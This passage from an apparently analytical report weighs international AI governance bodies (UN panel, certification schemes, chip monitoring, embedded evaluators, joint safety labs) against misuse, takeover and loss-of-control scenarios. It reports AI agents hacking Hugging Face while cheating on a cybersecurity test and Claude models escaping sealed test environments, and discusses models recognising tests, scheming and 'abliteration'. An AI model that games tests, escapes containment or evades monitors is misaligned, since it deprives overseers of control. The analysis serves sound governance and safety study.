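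The International AI Safety Report is older and narrower, dealing only with general-purpose AI. The British government commissioned it at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, with the support of 28 countries and the EU, and Bengio chairs it. An interim edition appeared in May 2024 and covered the technology's growing capabilities, risks such as malicious use and systemic effects, and methods for testing systems and reducing risk. The final version was due by February 2025. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) published a further edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, with more than 100 other experts, and shorter updates have appeared between editions.

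In its account of control, the UN panel draws on the 2026 edition for the claims that AI behaviour can diverge from human goals, that assurance of safety largely depends on developers' goodwill, and that policymakers face an "evidence dilemma", in which they must either act on weak evidence or wait for better evidence and risk acting too late. Because the UN panel cites the Safety Report and Bengio helps to lead both, their agreement is weaker confirmation than agreement between two unconnected groups would be.

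### How much can change between two reports

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of the tasks that a system can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a human expert would need. The United Nations panel draws on such work to report that this length doubles every four to seven months for certain software tasks. The panel's chart, adapted from the research group Epoch AI, shows a doubling time of 6.6 months for the longer trend and 4.6 months since October 2024.

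The growth between two reports is two raised to the power of the interval divided by the doubling time. With a doubling time of four months, the tasks become 2³ = 8 times as long in one year and 2⁹ = 512 times as long in three.

| Time between reports | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 4.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year (UN panel, Global AI Observatory) | 8 times | 6 times | 3 times |
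| 3 years (Kemp and colleagues' main assessments) | 512 times | 227 times | 35 times |
| 5 years (a fast IPCC cycle) | 32,768 times | about 8,400 times | 380 times |

Suppose the best systems can complete one-hour tasks when a report comes out. At the fastest rate in the table, they could complete eight-hour tasks by the next annual report, or 512-hour tasks (about 13 working weeks) if the next report came after three years.

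The larger numbers deserve little trust, because they extend a trend from a few years of data far beyond anything METR has measured. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR calls its measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current set of tasks, so its tests can't show whether the best systems are still on the trend. The tasks also come mostly from software and research, and a system that completes a task half the time may be useless for work that has to succeed. An eightfold increase in task length also doesn't mean an eightfold increase in danger. But the case against a three-year cycle doesn't depend on the fastest rate. Even with a doubling time of seven months, the tasks AI systems can complete would be 35 times as long by the next assessment.

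Measured results in cybersecurity show rapid change without any extrapolation. On CyberGym, which tests whether AI agents can reproduce known vulnerabilities in real software, the best success rate rose from 22.6% to 83.1% in about a year, according to the panel. Mozilla used to fix 20 to 30 security bugs a month in its Firefox browser, but in April 2026, with help from advanced models, it fixed 423. An annual report that went to press in mid-2025 would have left governments with badly outdated information by the following spring.

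### Would faster reports be enough?

Assessment broadly suits slow, contested risks and comes too late for a fast takeover, but the publication schedule is only part of the reason. An annual report published at a random point in the year would have a 75% chance of appearing during the nine months in which AI overtakes humans in *AI 2027*. A report published every three years would have a 25% chance.

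Even a monthly report would probably miss the decisive evidence, because in the story that evidence exists only inside OpenBrain. Pouget and colleagues note that the first International AI Safety Report relied on published sources and had no way to use classified or proprietary data. The UN panel has a similar problem, since it says government experts mostly receive the test data that developers choose to share. A register with access to models, or rewards for whistleblowers, would help more than a faster schedule. Companies would still have to give the register access to their models, and the register that Mulgan and colleagues describe covers systems that large numbers of people already use, so it would exclude a secret internal model.

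An assessment could still help against a fast takeover if it came years before the crisis. OpenBrain's committee had no rule for when to stop. The UN panel has already warned governments that models may recognise tests and that current oversight struggles with scheming. If governments accepted those findings now, they could agree in advance on what evidence would oblige a developer to withdraw a system. This is the best reply to the objection about speed, because governments would not need the report to alert them during the crisis. It follows from Ho and colleagues' point about acting before risks materialise.

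A slow catastrophe leaves more time to gather evidence, but the evidence may still be poor. The Institute for Law & AI survey cites two warnings about copying the IPCC. Roberts observes that almost two decades of multilateral scientific assessments preceded the IPCC. Bak-Coleman and colleagues add that climate scientists have rich data and well-understood mechanisms, while companies often restrict access to the data that would show how digital technology affects society. Maas and Villalobos conclude that, without decisive evidence, an AI panel might increase disagreement among researchers instead of settling it. Experts may therefore be least able to agree on the contested risks that seem to need an assessment most.

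Politics could also prevent a shared view from leading to an agreement. According to the UN panel, 75% of the computing power of the 500 largest known AI clusters is in the United States. Yet Washington argued against establishing the panel, according to *The UN’s New AI Panel* (2026), an opinion article in Fair Observer. Two Americans and two Chinese scientists serve on it, but they do not represent their governments. Tony Oweke, a former adviser to Kenya's UN mission who helped secure the panel's creation, told Stokel-Walker that winning American support for a larger UN role would be "an extremely uphill task". He also said that states can review the panel's powers only in 2027 or 2028.

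Changing how a report is approved can protect it from government interference but cannot make governments believe it. *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, would let an advisory council approve the report by a two-thirds majority if consensus failed, so a lone objector could no longer block publication, though it could still ignore the result. For the first International AI Safety Report, the British government gave the chair full editorial control. That allowed the writers to work quickly, but only a few dozen countries took part, most of them rich, and the Irish representative still recorded a concern that the tone was "excessively negative". The less official panels that Ho and colleagues suggest would also work quickly but have weak authority. That is a serious drawback for a body that can only persuade, but it is probably worth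 accepting when the alternative is a consensus that arrives years late.

The Fair Observer article complains instead that the UN panel neglects artificial general intelligence (AGI). It appeared in April 2026, three months before the panel's preliminary report, and calls Bengio the panel's only expert on AGI. The report does mention AGI only in passing, when it explains how people use the word "AI". But it also discusses loss of control and AI that contributes to AI research, and it expects self-improving agents in the long term, so it neglects the term more than the subject.

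The panel's plans support the complaint better. Resolution 79/325 allows it to publish thematic briefs, which could serve the same purpose as Kemp and colleagues' quick special reports. The panel's list of possible topics includes the environment, child safety, governance instruments, space, courts and financial markets, but not loss of control. The panel says the list is open, and it could add loss of control without asking states for a new mandate.

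### Verdicts for the four scenarios

For **misuse**, the grade is "named". Ho and colleagues want the commission to assess dangerous capabilities, and Mulgan and colleagues give the creation of pathogens as an example for their incident database. The UN panel writes that AI is progressively lowering the expertise needed to make biological agents, but that the actual extent of the risk remains poorly understood, so experts have a useful question to settle. A credible finding could persuade governments to require tests and safeguards. The finding would have to come before developers released a dangerous model's weights, because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. In the cyber cases of 2026, developers restricted access to their most capable models before the panel had published anything.

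A scientific assessment body could serve the **fast takeover** scenario, but only if its assessments lead to binding rules before the takeover begins. A report written during the nine months of *AI 2027* would lack evidence from inside the company, and governments would have almost no time to agree on a response.

**Gradual loss of control** is also rated "could serve", because it leaves time for many reports and the UN panel already studies parts of the process, such as the concentration of power and the weakening of people's ability to tell truth from falsehood. The panel cites an economic scenario in which output rises about tenfold while labour's share of income falls from around 60% towards zero, once AI performs more than about 80% of tasks. Judged by annual output, this would look like a great success, so an assessment body would also need to track which important decisions people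 still make and could reverse. The panel admits that existing evidence on how AI affects people and societies consists of snapshots, with little on the cumulative effect. Even if it did measure the decline in human control, many firms and governments would still have to respond to its reports by giving up profitable automation.

For **multipolar conflict**, the grade is "named", but only for rivalry between states. Mulgan and colleagues hope standardised incident reports would reduce miscommunication during an arms race, and the UN panel argues that shared standards could prevent a race to the bottom. Ho and colleagues, however, give consensus-building a "No" for managing geopolitical risk. The UN panel's mandate excludes military AI, so it does not cover Critch's automated war, but it can study harmful interaction among civilian AI systems. It already lists miscoordination, conflict and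 collusion between agents as risks, and warns that testing agents one at a time cannot detect them.

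## Which scenarios do standards, certification and inspection bodies assume?

A scientific panel can persuade governments that a danger exists, but it cannot write rules or check that anyone follows them. Proposals for bodies that would do this often combine four functions in one agency: setting standards, helping states apply them, monitoring compliance, and controlling inputs such as chips. The first two help governments that want to regulate AI, and the last two restrain governments that would rather not.

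### Willing governments and tempted ones

A regulator in a small country may want developers to test for dangerous capabilities but not know which tests work. With an international standard, it doesn't have to find out alone. Ho and colleagues add that a standard puts pressure on governments that have no safety rules yet, and makes later international agreements easier to draft. Support for implementation helps a regulator that has the standard but lacks the staff and laboratories to apply it. Both functions are designed for a government that is willing to act but lacks knowledge or money.

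Monitoring is instead meant for cases where a government is tempted to break an agreement. A government that expects an economic or military advantage from AI might sign the agreement and then let its companies skip the tests. Better advice would not help, because the government already knows what the tests are.

Input control is meant for cases where some governments or private groups would reject the rules or break them despite inspections, so other states deny them the inputs they need. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands already do this without an international body, by restricting sales of AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Input control is the only one of the four functions that a few states can impose on another without its consent.

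An agency that only sets standards and trains regulators can do a lot about careless developers in badly regulated countries, but very little about two great powers that race despite understanding the risk.

### The Advanced AI Governance Organization

Ho and colleagues propose an Advanced AI Governance Organization with two objectives, weighted according to the problem it faces. One is to spread and harmonise regulation through standards and support. The other is to monitor compliance where states have an incentive to undercut one another. The paper's summary table also gives the organisation control of inputs, but the description lists only standards, support and, "perhaps", monitoring.

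They see three main difficulties. First, international standard-setting is slow, so the organisation might have to rely on faster expert bodies or let a small group of leading AI states deal with urgent risks first. Second, such a group can decide more easily but may find it harder to recruit other countries later. Third, it is hard to decide which systems to cover, because a model that was at the frontier a year ago may now be both outdated and widely available.

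The most serious difficulty is monitoring across major geopolitical divides. In a footnote, Ho and colleagues say they expect adequate monitoring to be "highly difficult" in such cases and more feasible for smaller rivalries. Monitoring is thus hardest between the states whose race would be most dangerous. Ho and colleagues add that major powers might share an interest in the safety of advanced systems, in which case they would have less reason to cheat.

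### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify jurisdictions rather than firms or AI projects. A country would get a certificate if its own oversight of AI met international standards. Certified countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains use AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries specialised chips. Applying these bans could be a condition of certification, so a country that kept trading with an uncertified one could lose its own certificate.

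Suppose a certified country, Arcadia, has one large AI developer. The rules require a test of whether each new model helps amateurs make biological weapons. Arcadia's regulator waives the test because the government wants the model on sale before a foreign competitor's. Auditors from the organisation discover the waiver, Arcadia refuses to reverse it, and the organisation withdraws the certificate. Other countries stop buying Arcadia's AI services and its cars, which contain AI, and chip deliveries to Arcadia end. Carmakers who have never dealt with the developer now have a strong reason to demand that the government enforce the test. Once it does, the auditors return and Arcadia can get its certificate back.

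This approach protects trade secrets, because international officials would not have to examine a company's models, and it leaves national regulators the power to fine and close firms. Ho and colleagues cite a precedent in FATF, the anti-money-laundering body, whose standards many states adopt without being full members because they think it is in their interest. They compare import bans on AI to the way states close their airspace to flights from countries that lack certification from ICAO, the aviation body.

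But AI is harder to recognise at a border than an aircraft, and customs officers would struggle to tell whether a foreign supplier had used an uncertified model to design a pump. The size of the offender matters too. Most countries could do without Arcadia's cars, but if the United States lost its certificate, the countries punishing it would have to give up many of the AI services they depend on. They might well overlook the breach.

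The sanction is also slow. It doesn't take the dangerous model offline, and exporters need time to lose money and lobby their government. Certification mainly deters governments that care about trade and expect auditors to catch them. A government that believes it is months away from decisive technological superiority may not care much about car exports. As the title indicates, the scheme is for civilian AI, so a military project would fall outside it.

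### Belfield's agency and the control of chips

Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, which he dates to September 2024, uses access to chips as the incentive. His scheme starts with national law. Companies would notify their government before a very large training run, and later would have to submit a safety case, a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, as operators of nuclear power plants do. They would also protect their models against theft, have them independently tested before release, and report how they use their data centres. The International AI Agency would harmonise and monitor these national regimes.

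A Secure Chips Agreement would support the agency by barring states without an agency-certified regime from importing the most advanced AI chips. To make this work, participants would first give each of these chips a unique identity and enter it in a registry. They would then track each chip from owner to owner, with random audits, and later add security features to the chips. Finally, they would link the agreement to the agency's safeguards.

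If Arcadia broke the rules under this scheme, its AI developer would be unable to buy the next generation of chips, but its carmakers would be unaffected. This punishment is more precise and probably easier for other countries to bear. The developer would still have the chips it already owned. A state with a good chip industry could ignore the agreement, and long-lasting export controls give states good reason to build their own chip industries.

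Belfield admits that building these institutions may take years or decades. He says his main assumption is that progress will keep depending on ever larger amounts of computation, which would let international rules concentrate on the five to ten biggest companies. By his count, each sensitive nuclear product under export control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. He says his scenarios would be much less motivating if algorithms improved a lot or developers learned to spread training over many small sites.

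### What inspectors can verify now

Large sites are the easiest to find. Belfield estimates that by 2030 the biggest training run could use 5 gigawatts of power, as much as a city of a million people, and the equivalent of tens of millions of Nvidia H100 chips. Nobody could hide such a site from satellites and electricity companies for long.

It is harder to tell whether anyone is using the chips for an undeclared project. One method, which Belfield takes from Shavit (2023), is to send cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to return a solution in time may be in use for a secret training run. The auditor learns that the chip is in use but nothing about the work it is doing.

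Random checks of this kind can detect secret use with relatively few tests. If a fraction *f* of the chips is in secret use and an auditor tests *n* chips at random, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. With one chip in a hundred in secret use, 300 tests give a 95% chance of detection, whether the country has a hundred thousand chips or ten million. But the formula assumes that nobody can fake an answer and that the registry lists every chip, because auditors can't sample a smuggled chip that was never registered.

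The hardest problem is establishing what a chip is computing without exposing secrets. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp, Marks and colleagues, 2025) finds that states could eventually verify compliance with rules on large-scale AI in six largely independent ways. One uses security features inside the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. Many of the technologies do not exist yet or have not faced serious attempts to defeat them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion.

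For now, inspectors could find the big data centres, count chips, compare records and interview staff, but they could not prove to a suspicious rival that a particular training run followed a treaty. Methods that depend on people, such as interviews, need the least new technology, but they work only if the government or company lets its people talk.

### What the leaders asked for in September 2026

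On 21 September 2026, President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Twenty-two leaders representing 20 countries and the European Commission signed at the launch, including those of Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa. The United States, China, Britain and France were absent (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*).

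The leaders ask for three things:

- Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
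- UN member states should build on existing mechanisms and consider founding a new international body. It could write standards, "enable verification" and call governments together once AI systems pass certain levels of capability.

Most of this repeats functions from the 2023 lists. The leaders want standards, support for countries that lack expertise, and a cautious form of monitoring, since an institution that "enables" verification might leave inspections to others. They do not mention chips or any other input. They add two functions to Ho and colleagues' eight: shared incident reports and the power to convene states.

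Convening is the more interesting addition because it would start when AI reaches a certain capability, not when an annual report is due. But the leaders do not specify any thresholds, and someone, most likely the developer's own staff, would have to notice that a system had crossed one. The statement requires testing only before deployment, so an internal model could cross a threshold months before any test was due.

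The signatories' motives are mixed. They worry about control, citing AI systems that recently got around testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems. *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*, from the Romanian outlet DCNews, lists three major dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous killer robots. These fit misuse and war better than takeover. According to the same article, Stubb told Politico that he would prefer something like the IAEA within the UN, but wanted to keep other options open so that nobody would reject the idea just because of the UN connection. *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development*, from Anews, reports that Støre also compared the institution to the IAEA. OpenAI's leaders had made a similar comparison in 2023.

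In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights group in Berlin, argues that the leaders have misunderstood the problem because governments are losing control of the companies, not of the technology. He says a world agreement would take years to negotiate, while the EU and the United States could already hold developers liable under existing law. His argument counts strongly against waiting for a new institution but less strongly against creating one, because American and European courts cannot reassure Washington or Beijing about what the other is building.

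Seven weeks later, nine governments and nine companies signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026). Britain and France joined this time, along with Japan, Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. The American and Chinese governments did not sign, and neither did Google, Meta or xAI. The signatories promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models and explicitly include misalignment and loss of control among the risks it should address. They also promise to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format.

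The Paris text goes further than the September one on internal use. Developers commit to having mechanisms that can shut down their models "including during training and internal use". But nobody outside the company gets the right to order a shutdown, and the signatories agree only to explore whether a "cooperation mechanism" for reporting incidents would help. Florian Martin-Bariteau of the University of Ottawa told Global News that he had nothing against the contents but "it will never work" without regulators to follow up (*Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?*).

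### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators embedded in AI companies could start work before states reach any agreement. In September 2026, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed such evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly endorsed the idea, according to the CNBC report *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, reposted by Formosa Deportiva. Companies that signed a voluntary accord at the White House that month also pledged to work with external auditors or evaluators.

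On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's. METR is a non-profit that measures how long a task AI systems can complete. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, but cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic says it cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, and METR may publicly challenge a redaction without revealing what it covers. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, has less access and needs approval to publish.

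These evaluators perform a version of "monitor compliance", with the company's own promises and risk reports as the standard. They also provide a continuous view of the company's unreleased models, which none of the three designs above secures. If OpenBrain in *AI 2027* had employed such a team, outsiders would have read the safety researchers' memo about Agent-4 before the committee voted. They could not have stopped the project, but they could have published, and two changed votes would have reversed the committee's 6–4 decision.

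The evaluators' independence is less certain. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, and Reuters reported that both had sought significant control over what the evaluators could publish, though Anthropic later became more open. Anthropic will pay Accenture, another of its evaluators, directly. The two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that nobody who does other significant business with a lab should do this work. OpenAI was still finalising its contracts in October. Two researchers there said they believed the company had dismissed them over how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and says they broke its rules on sensitive information.

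The pledges do little to build trust between states. The Chinese government has no particular reason to trust an American non-profit that an American company selected, and it would see only what the non-profit published. A treaty could turn the same arrangement into an international inspectorate by letting other states help choose the evaluators, but none of the pledges includes this.

### Few, large and answerable

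The designs all assume that danger comes from a few large developers whom inspectors can find and governments can punish. That is a reasonable description of who trains the most capable models, but a less accurate one of where harm could start.

A model can do harm while only its developer is using it, for instance by sabotaging research or helping to build a more capable successor. The assumption that the developer is large and easy to locate still holds in this case, but a rule that begins at release comes too late. Belfield's safety case would begin before training, and he also wants independent evaluations throughout training. The certification scheme could cover internal use if the international standard did. This is the easiest of the gaps to close, because it depends on how a rule is worded.

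**Open weights.** Once a developer publishes a model's weights, misuse is no longer limited to a few large actors. Withdrawing a country's certificate does not remove the copies already in circulation, and running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. In the Paris declaration, developers acknowledge the risk that users will remove a model's safeguards, including by "abliteration", but promise no particular remedy. Abliteration edits a model so that it stops refusing requests. An international body could help only by requiring tests before publication, and one uncertified country with a capable developer would be enough to make that requirement ineffective.

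Falling training costs also weaken rules based on computation. Several governments have used 10²⁶ operations as the threshold for extra scrutiny of a training run. Belfield expects the threshold to rise so that it continues to affect only a few frontier systems. But Ho and colleagues cite a tenfold fall in training costs every two years, so a rising threshold could exempt systems that more developers can afford to train.

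Suppose that a dangerous ability first appears in a model trained with 10²⁶ operations, and that the cost of reproducing it falls entirely because of better algorithms. Four years later, a developer could reproduce the ability with 10²⁴ operations. By Belfield's figures, the largest training runs grow 10,000-fold between GPT-4 in 2023 and 2030, or about 190-fold in four years. A threshold that kept pace with them would by then be near 2 × 10²⁸, some 20,000 times more than the dangerous model needs. Cheaper chips account for part of the falling cost, so the true gap would be smaller, but even a threshold fixed at 10²⁶ would miss the model. Inspection can provide some time after a new danger appears at the frontier, perhaps a few years, and others must use it to prepare defences.

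**AI outside its operator's control.** In July 2026, OpenAI's internal agents hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. In separate incidents, Claude models escaped test environments that Anthropic had meant to seal off and entered other organisations' systems. Both developers are large and easy to locate, as Belfield's proposal requires, but neither intended to break a rule. The threat of losing chips or markets would therefore not have deterred the attacks directly, though it might have made the developers more careful about containment.

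According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the attack took place on 11–13 July, and OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. An inspector who relied on what the company knew would have found out a week after the attack ended. Chip monitoring might be more useful here than its designers intended. An AI system that secretly used a data centre for its own purposes would create activity that matched no declared project, and a random check could reveal it even if the operator suspected nothing. Systems that spread to many ordinary computers would escape this check, and no government could punish them.

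### How the functions grade

The table applies the coverage test to each function.

| Function | Misuse | Fast takeover | Gradual loss of control | Multipolar conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set standards | Named | Could serve | Could serve | Could serve |
| Support implementation | Named | Does not reach | Does not reach | Does not reach |
| Monitor compliance | Named | Could serve | Does not reach | Named, between states |
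| Control inputs | Named | Could serve | Does not reach | Named, between states |

These bodies fit misuse scenarios best. Ho and colleagues and Belfield both write about malicious people with chemical, biological or cyber weapons, and all four functions act on the developers and governments who could prevent such people from getting a dangerous model. The protection is strongest while only a few companies can build such a model, and it ends for any model whose weights are public.

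Standards, certification and inspection bodies could help against a fast takeover only if their rules already applied to internal models when the crisis started. Belfield and the signatories in Paris both include loss of control among the subjects of evaluation, but neither text describes a takeover within months, so the grade stays at "could serve". Trade sanctions and refused chip deliveries are too slow. A licence that a regulator can suspend during training, with evaluators already on site, might be fast enough. Support for implementation would not help in this scenario because the first developers to face it will probably work in countries with plenty of expertise.

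To address gradual loss of control, monitoring and support would need a standard that limits which decisions people may hand over to AI, and none of these texts contains one. Certification would suit such a standard quite well, because it applies to whole countries and this scenario leaves years for trade sanctions to work.

Monitoring and input control are meant to address rivalry between states, and the obstacles to them are more political and technical than conceptual. Neither the United States nor China has signed either of the 2026 texts, and inspectors cannot yet prove what a chip computed. Input control can also make rivalry worse, since a state that loses access to chips may see the rule as an attack and build its own supply. Standards are marked "could serve" in the last column because they could require developers to test how AI systems interact.

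## Which scenarios do joint safety research and shared access to AI assume?

A regulator can order developers to keep their models under control, but the order achieves little if nobody knows how to do that. People who propose joint safety research think this technical knowledge is what's missing, and they expect developers to adopt it in time. People who propose shared access worry more about who has advanced AI. They fear that poorer countries will miss its benefits, or that states afraid of falling behind will race to get it. Both require states and companies to pool money, staff or models, so many proposals combine them.

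### A laboratory for AI safety

Ho and colleagues propose an AI Safety Project modelled on CERN and ITER, the international fusion reactor project. It would have a great deal of computing power, its own engineers, and access to advanced models through agreements with the leading developers. Its researchers would work out how to detect dangerous capabilities and unreliable behaviour, reduce them in training, and secure and monitor models in use. The founders would probably be those most worried about the risks, such as the American and British governments, AI companies and civil society groups. Other countries would need to join later, because their developers might otherwise ignore the results.

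Part of the case for joint safety research is economic. A developer that invents a better safety test bears the whole cost, while its competitors can use the test for free, so every developer has a reason to spend too little on safety. Governments could jointly fund the shortfall. Ho and colleagues propose publishing the safety findings for everyone and letting members share or cheaply license any commercially valuable inventions, as CERN does.

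Similar proposals from spring 2023 expressed more alarm. Ho and colleagues cite a Politico essay by Samuel Hammond, who repeated his argument in the Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023). He pointed to forecasters who then expected artificial general intelligence in 2026 and named superintelligence as the next milestone. Salon's *Why we need a Manhattan Project for AI safety* (2023) calls for a "San Francisco Project" with an existential mandate. Ho and colleagues want systems that are reliable and harder to misuse, and they never mention a takeover when describing their project. Fear of a takeover may have inspired the idea, but their version would make just as much sense to someone who feared only malfunctions and criminals.

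"CERN for AI" is a looser label. The Institute for Law & AI survey describes a version by Philipp Slusallek, a German AI researcher, in which data and knowledge would flow freely between collaborators. LAION, a network for open-source AI, wants the United States and its allies to build a facility with at least 100,000 top-end AI chips. Charlotte Stix would spread the work over a network of affiliated laboratories with one headquarters. These three designs would mainly speed up AI development in general. Safety is more prominent in Fischer and Wenger's "neutral hub", which would study the risks to society alongside basic research, and in de Neufville and Baum's clearinghouse, meant to correct underinvestment in ethics and safety. All five leave other developers free to continue their own work, unlike research monopolies such as the Multilateral AGI Consortium (MAGIC).

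An open laboratory that speeds up AI in general could lead to dangerous capabilities sooner, so calling a proposal a CERN for AI does not show whether it would reduce risk. LAION's facility would also be too small to keep building frontier models of its own. If the chips were comparable, it would have less than a hundredth as many as Belfield expects the largest training run of 2030 to use. It could run many safety experiments, but its researchers would still need the companies' models.

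### Would the results arrive in time?

The Safety Project could prevent a catastrophe only if its researchers found a method that worked and developers adopted it before they built the system that needed it. If an international laboratory had developed a much more reliable test for deception two years before the crisis in *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's committee would have had better evidence and might have voted to stop using Agent-4. But the test might not have worked on Agent-4, because the laboratory would have tried it out on weaker models. The committee could also have ignored a clear result because it feared its Chinese rival.

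Ho and colleagues themselves raise two objections. The first is that the project might draw safety researchers away from the companies, which need them in-house. They suggest giving company researchers joint appointments or advisory roles, and they expect the problem to shrink if safety becomes a profession separate from development. Joint appointments are sensible, though people who know one company's secrets would work alongside its competitors' staff.

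That worsens the other difficulty, giving researchers access to models. A researcher with enough access could copy a model's weights, train an imitation on its outputs, or learn how the developer built it. Ho and colleagues propose restricting membership, keeping information in separate compartments, and matching each researcher's access to their work. Researchers can develop tests, or try to provoke a model into misbehaving, by sending it queries over the internet as customers do. Research on a model's internal workings requires the weights, but older and less sensitive models may be enough.

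This answer works for most of the research. It is weakest where a danger appears only in the newest systems, as might happen with a model that can tell when it is being tested. METR's access at Anthropic shows that a company may open its newest models to a few outsiders it chooses, but a laboratory with staff from dozens of countries would find it much harder to get the same terms.

Kaushik and Korda, in *Panic about overhyped AI risk*, criticise comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons more generally. According to the Institute for Law & AI, they also think a government megaproject could not massively accelerate safety research. The Manhattan Project had a single goal, whereas on AI safety "ten thousand researchers have ten thousand different ideas on what it means". This is a strong objection to Hammond's analogy, and to ITER as a model, since ITER also exists to make one machine work.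 It is a weaker objection to CERN as a model, because many teams there run different experiments on shared equipment. Ho and colleagues don't answer Kaushik and Korda, but the project they propose would also cover several kinds of research. Researchers can share computers without agreeing on what alignment means, though they would still have to decide whose experiments got the computers and could hardly promise governments a solution by a certain date.

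### Two reasons to share advanced AI

Ho and colleagues' Frontier AI Collaborative would be a partnership of governments and companies. It could buy access to existing systems from the leading developers, pay them to adapt their technology, or develop its own systems. One model for it is Gavi, which negotiates bulk contracts for vaccines in poor countries. Another is the IAEA's nuclear fuel bank, which shares a dangerous technology under certain conditions.

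The more familiar purpose is development. Private companies may build systems that work badly in minority languages, charge more than poor countries can pay, or refuse the deep access that local developers need. The Collaborative would pool members' money and development aid to fill these gaps and to pay for education and infrastructure. Ho and colleagues doubt that this would be the best use of aid, because the obstacles are much more basic than a lack of access to AI.

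The second purpose, which they call more speculative, is to make rivalry between states less dangerous. They would offer membership to countries that accept stricter regulation or limits on military AI. A neutral coalition with its own capable AI might also make falling behind in a race less disastrous for a state, because the state could rely on the coalition's technology.

The Institute for Law & AI survey describes Stafford and Trager's argument that such a bargain could work when one state clearly leads and the others have little hope of catching up. The leader keeps its lead, and the laggards get technology they could not have built. Stafford and Trager call this the "Hopeless Laggard effect". By the same reasoning, a state two months behind, like China in *AI 2027*, has much less reason to give up the race. The bargain therefore suits the many countries outside the race better than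 the two in it. Stafford and Trager also suggest that the leader could share the wealth from AI instead of the technology, which would avoid spreading dangerous models.

Kemp and colleagues proposed a UN AI Research Organisation (UNAIRO), funded by a pool of government money. It would mainly build AI in the public interest, such as by helping to meet the UN's development goals, and secondarily do basic research as safely as possible. They want to channel AI talent into cooperation. In the wider system, they would give votes to other groups as well as states, as the International Labour Organization does. Because UNAIRO would build its own systems, it would not have to negotiate with companies for access to their models, but it would need enough money to compete with them for staff and chips.

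The long-term dangers that Kemp and colleagues list include military miscalculation and human-level AI that does not share society's values. They say such AI could cause catastrophe by accident or through strategic misuse. They don't explain how UNAIRO would prevent either danger. Presumably, researchers who cooperate under the UN are not racing for a rival state or company, but that would help only if UNAIRO hired a large share of the best researchers.

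### Protection after a dangerous model exists

The Collaborative would also have a defensive role. Early access to capable AI would give its experts a head start in studying the threats that other systems might soon pose. They could use this AI to repair security flaws in critical infrastructure, counter disinformation campaigns, identify misuse or failures of deployed systems, and monitor compliance with regulations. Ho and colleagues think this defensive role would be especially useful if training costs fell so far that many people could build dangerous models.

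Very few of their eight functions would still help at that point. Standards, licences and chip controls influence whoever builds or releases a model, not criminals who already have a copy. The Collaborative would instead protect the targets of attacks. If it found a flaw in a power grid's software and the operator fixed it, an attack through that flaw would fail whichever model the attackers used.

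This protection depends on the coalition getting access to a model before attackers do. Suppose attackers can afford a hundredth of what the first developer spent on a model. If training costs kept falling at the rate Ho and colleagues cite, the attackers could train an equally capable one after four years. If the coalition got access to the original after one year, it would have three years to find flaws and get them repaired. But if the attackers stole the weights in the first month, they would have the model eleven months before the coalition.

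Mozilla's surge in security fixes for Firefox shows that AI can already speed up this kind of defence. Mozilla can update its own browser quickly, but a hospital or water company may run old software for years. The defence is much weaker against biological weapons than against cyberattacks, since none of the uses that Ho and colleagues list would stop a pathogen after its release.

### Spreading the capability it is meant to contain

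A model that can find flaws in a power grid's software can also help someone attack the grid. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that systems powerful enough for protective work may pose an exceptional risk of misuse. Wide access makes it easier to imitate a model, and each additional site that stores the weights is another place where someone could steal them.

They reply that the Collaborative would need a clear mandate, members who understand the dangers, and strict limits on moving its models' weights. It might also have to exclude states likely to use AI for non-peaceful purposes, or admit only states that have joined a governance regime. These precautions would make the Collaborative safer but less neutral. An excluded state might see it as another rival with advanced AI and race harder.

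The Collaborative's two purposes conflict here. Spreading benefits requires many users, while protective work needs only a small team with a powerful model and a way to deliver repairs to everyone. A Collaborative could share the repairs with all its members but limit access to the model to a few of its staff. That would probably be the safest version, but it would do little for a country that wants to build its own AI industry. Ho and colleagues leave open whether anyone can balance the two purposes.

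### The network of national institutes

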